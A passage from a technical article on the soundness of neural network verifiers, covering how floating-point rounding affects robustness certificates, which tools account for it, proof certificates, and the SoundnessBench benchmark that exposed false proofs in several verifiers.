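| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The float32 results for Murray's method use the high-precision measurements. Without them, the CIFAR-10 figure drops to 16.96%. The float32 results for GPUPoly come from a modified version that undercounts its rounding error. The released float32 version proved almost nothing on four of the five datasets. GPUPoly loses more than Murray's method because it adds a rounding term to each product in its analysis, and these terms build up through the network.

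Murray used image networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours the Lipschitz method, but GPUPoly had to cover only a box that fits inside the ball of radius r, which made its task easier. The drop within each method is therefore more informative than the difference between the methods.

In float64, which has 53 binary digits of precision, neither method lost any certificates by accounting for rounding. Running the deployed network in float64 may therefore be the simplest remedy where it is fast enough. In float16, neither method could prove anything. Murray's check also rejected every certificate for the networks with large biases, which is correct when rounding error can exceed the margin.

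Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but ran the experiments with a separate Python program that has no machine-checked proof. The program computes norms in float64 and tracks the errors. This took 5.5 seconds for MNIST and 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10, while exact fractions took 17 minutes and 19 hours.

The same correction would work for a Lipschitz search. If rounding changes the score by at most D anywhere in the box, the final lower bound must be reduced by 2D. One D accounts for measured scores that are too high, and the other accounts for deployed network outputs that are lower than the exact ones. DeepGO's published algorithm doesn't include this correction.

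### Which tools account for rounding

According to Murray's survey, most leading verifiers assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. They include α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV. PyRAT uses outward rounding for its own calculations. DeepPoly (the bound-propagation method behind GPUPoly) and FMIPVerify (which uses mixed-integer programming) also account for rounding in the network. But Murray notes that researchers have tested FMIPVerify only on networks much smaller than those in the table, with images of 7 by 7 pixels.

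Competition results therefore mostly concern networks evaluated in exact arithmetic, while the organisers check counterexamples by running the network in floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version and the type of processor so that others can reproduce their checks. They acknowledge that, whatever version and processor are chosen, the results in borderline cases still depend on the implementation.

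To guard against its own errors, a verifier can produce a proof certificate, which records enough information for a small separate program to check the verifier's conclusion. Users then don't have to trust the verifier's search. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing verifiers are tied to a specific tool and can't check the results of most others.

Such a certificate would be easy to add to a Lipschitz search. For one input, it would contain K, a proof that K is valid, and the list of evaluated points with their scores. The checker would recompute the lowest point of each gap, which it could do in exact fractions. For V with K = 2 and ε = 0.01, there are 13 scores and 12 gaps. For bound propagation with splitting, the certificate would list the cases with their slopes and multipliers. The checker would only have to recompute the bounds, without repeating the optimisation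 that found these values.

### Benchmarks that catch false proofs

If one tool proves a property and no other tool can refute it, the proof may be correct or the violation may be hard to find. SoundnessBench removes this doubt by using networks with planted counterexamples, so any proof on one of its 206 instances with a hidden counterexample must be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers and found that three gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each block of values with its mean. The tests on these networks comprised ten instances, each with a hidden counterexample. Both tools wrongly verified all ten when they split on activations. When they split on inputs, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified seven and NeuralSAT four. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on one tanh network and two small vision transformers.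 PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither supported the transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use a library called auto_LiRPA. It assumed that neighbouring pooling blocks never overlap or leave gaps, and returned wrong bounds without warning when they did. The developers have since fixed it. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect its connection to an external solver. The shared bug is a warning about comparing tools, because two verifiers that agree may be running the same faulty code.

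The theory behind linear bound propagation was correct, but one assumption about one type of layer was wrong. A user could not have found this error by reading only the proofs.

A tool can pass SoundnessBench and still be unsound, because the benchmark's networks are small and cover only a few kinds of layer. The benchmark would also be a poor test for Lipschitz search, because every instance has at least 10 inputs and a search with a certified K would rarely finish. A version with one to four inputs and narrow dips in the score would be more useful, because it could quickly show whether a tool relies on sampled constants.

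Developers can also build checks into the verifier. ACT, a 2026 competition entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs lie within the bounds ACT has computed. Any output outside them reveals a bug. A Lipschitz tool could check slopes in the same way. If the slope between two evaluated points exceeds K by more than rounding could explain, K is too small. This check would take almost no extra computation, since the search has already computed the scores, but passing it wouldn't prove that K is valid.
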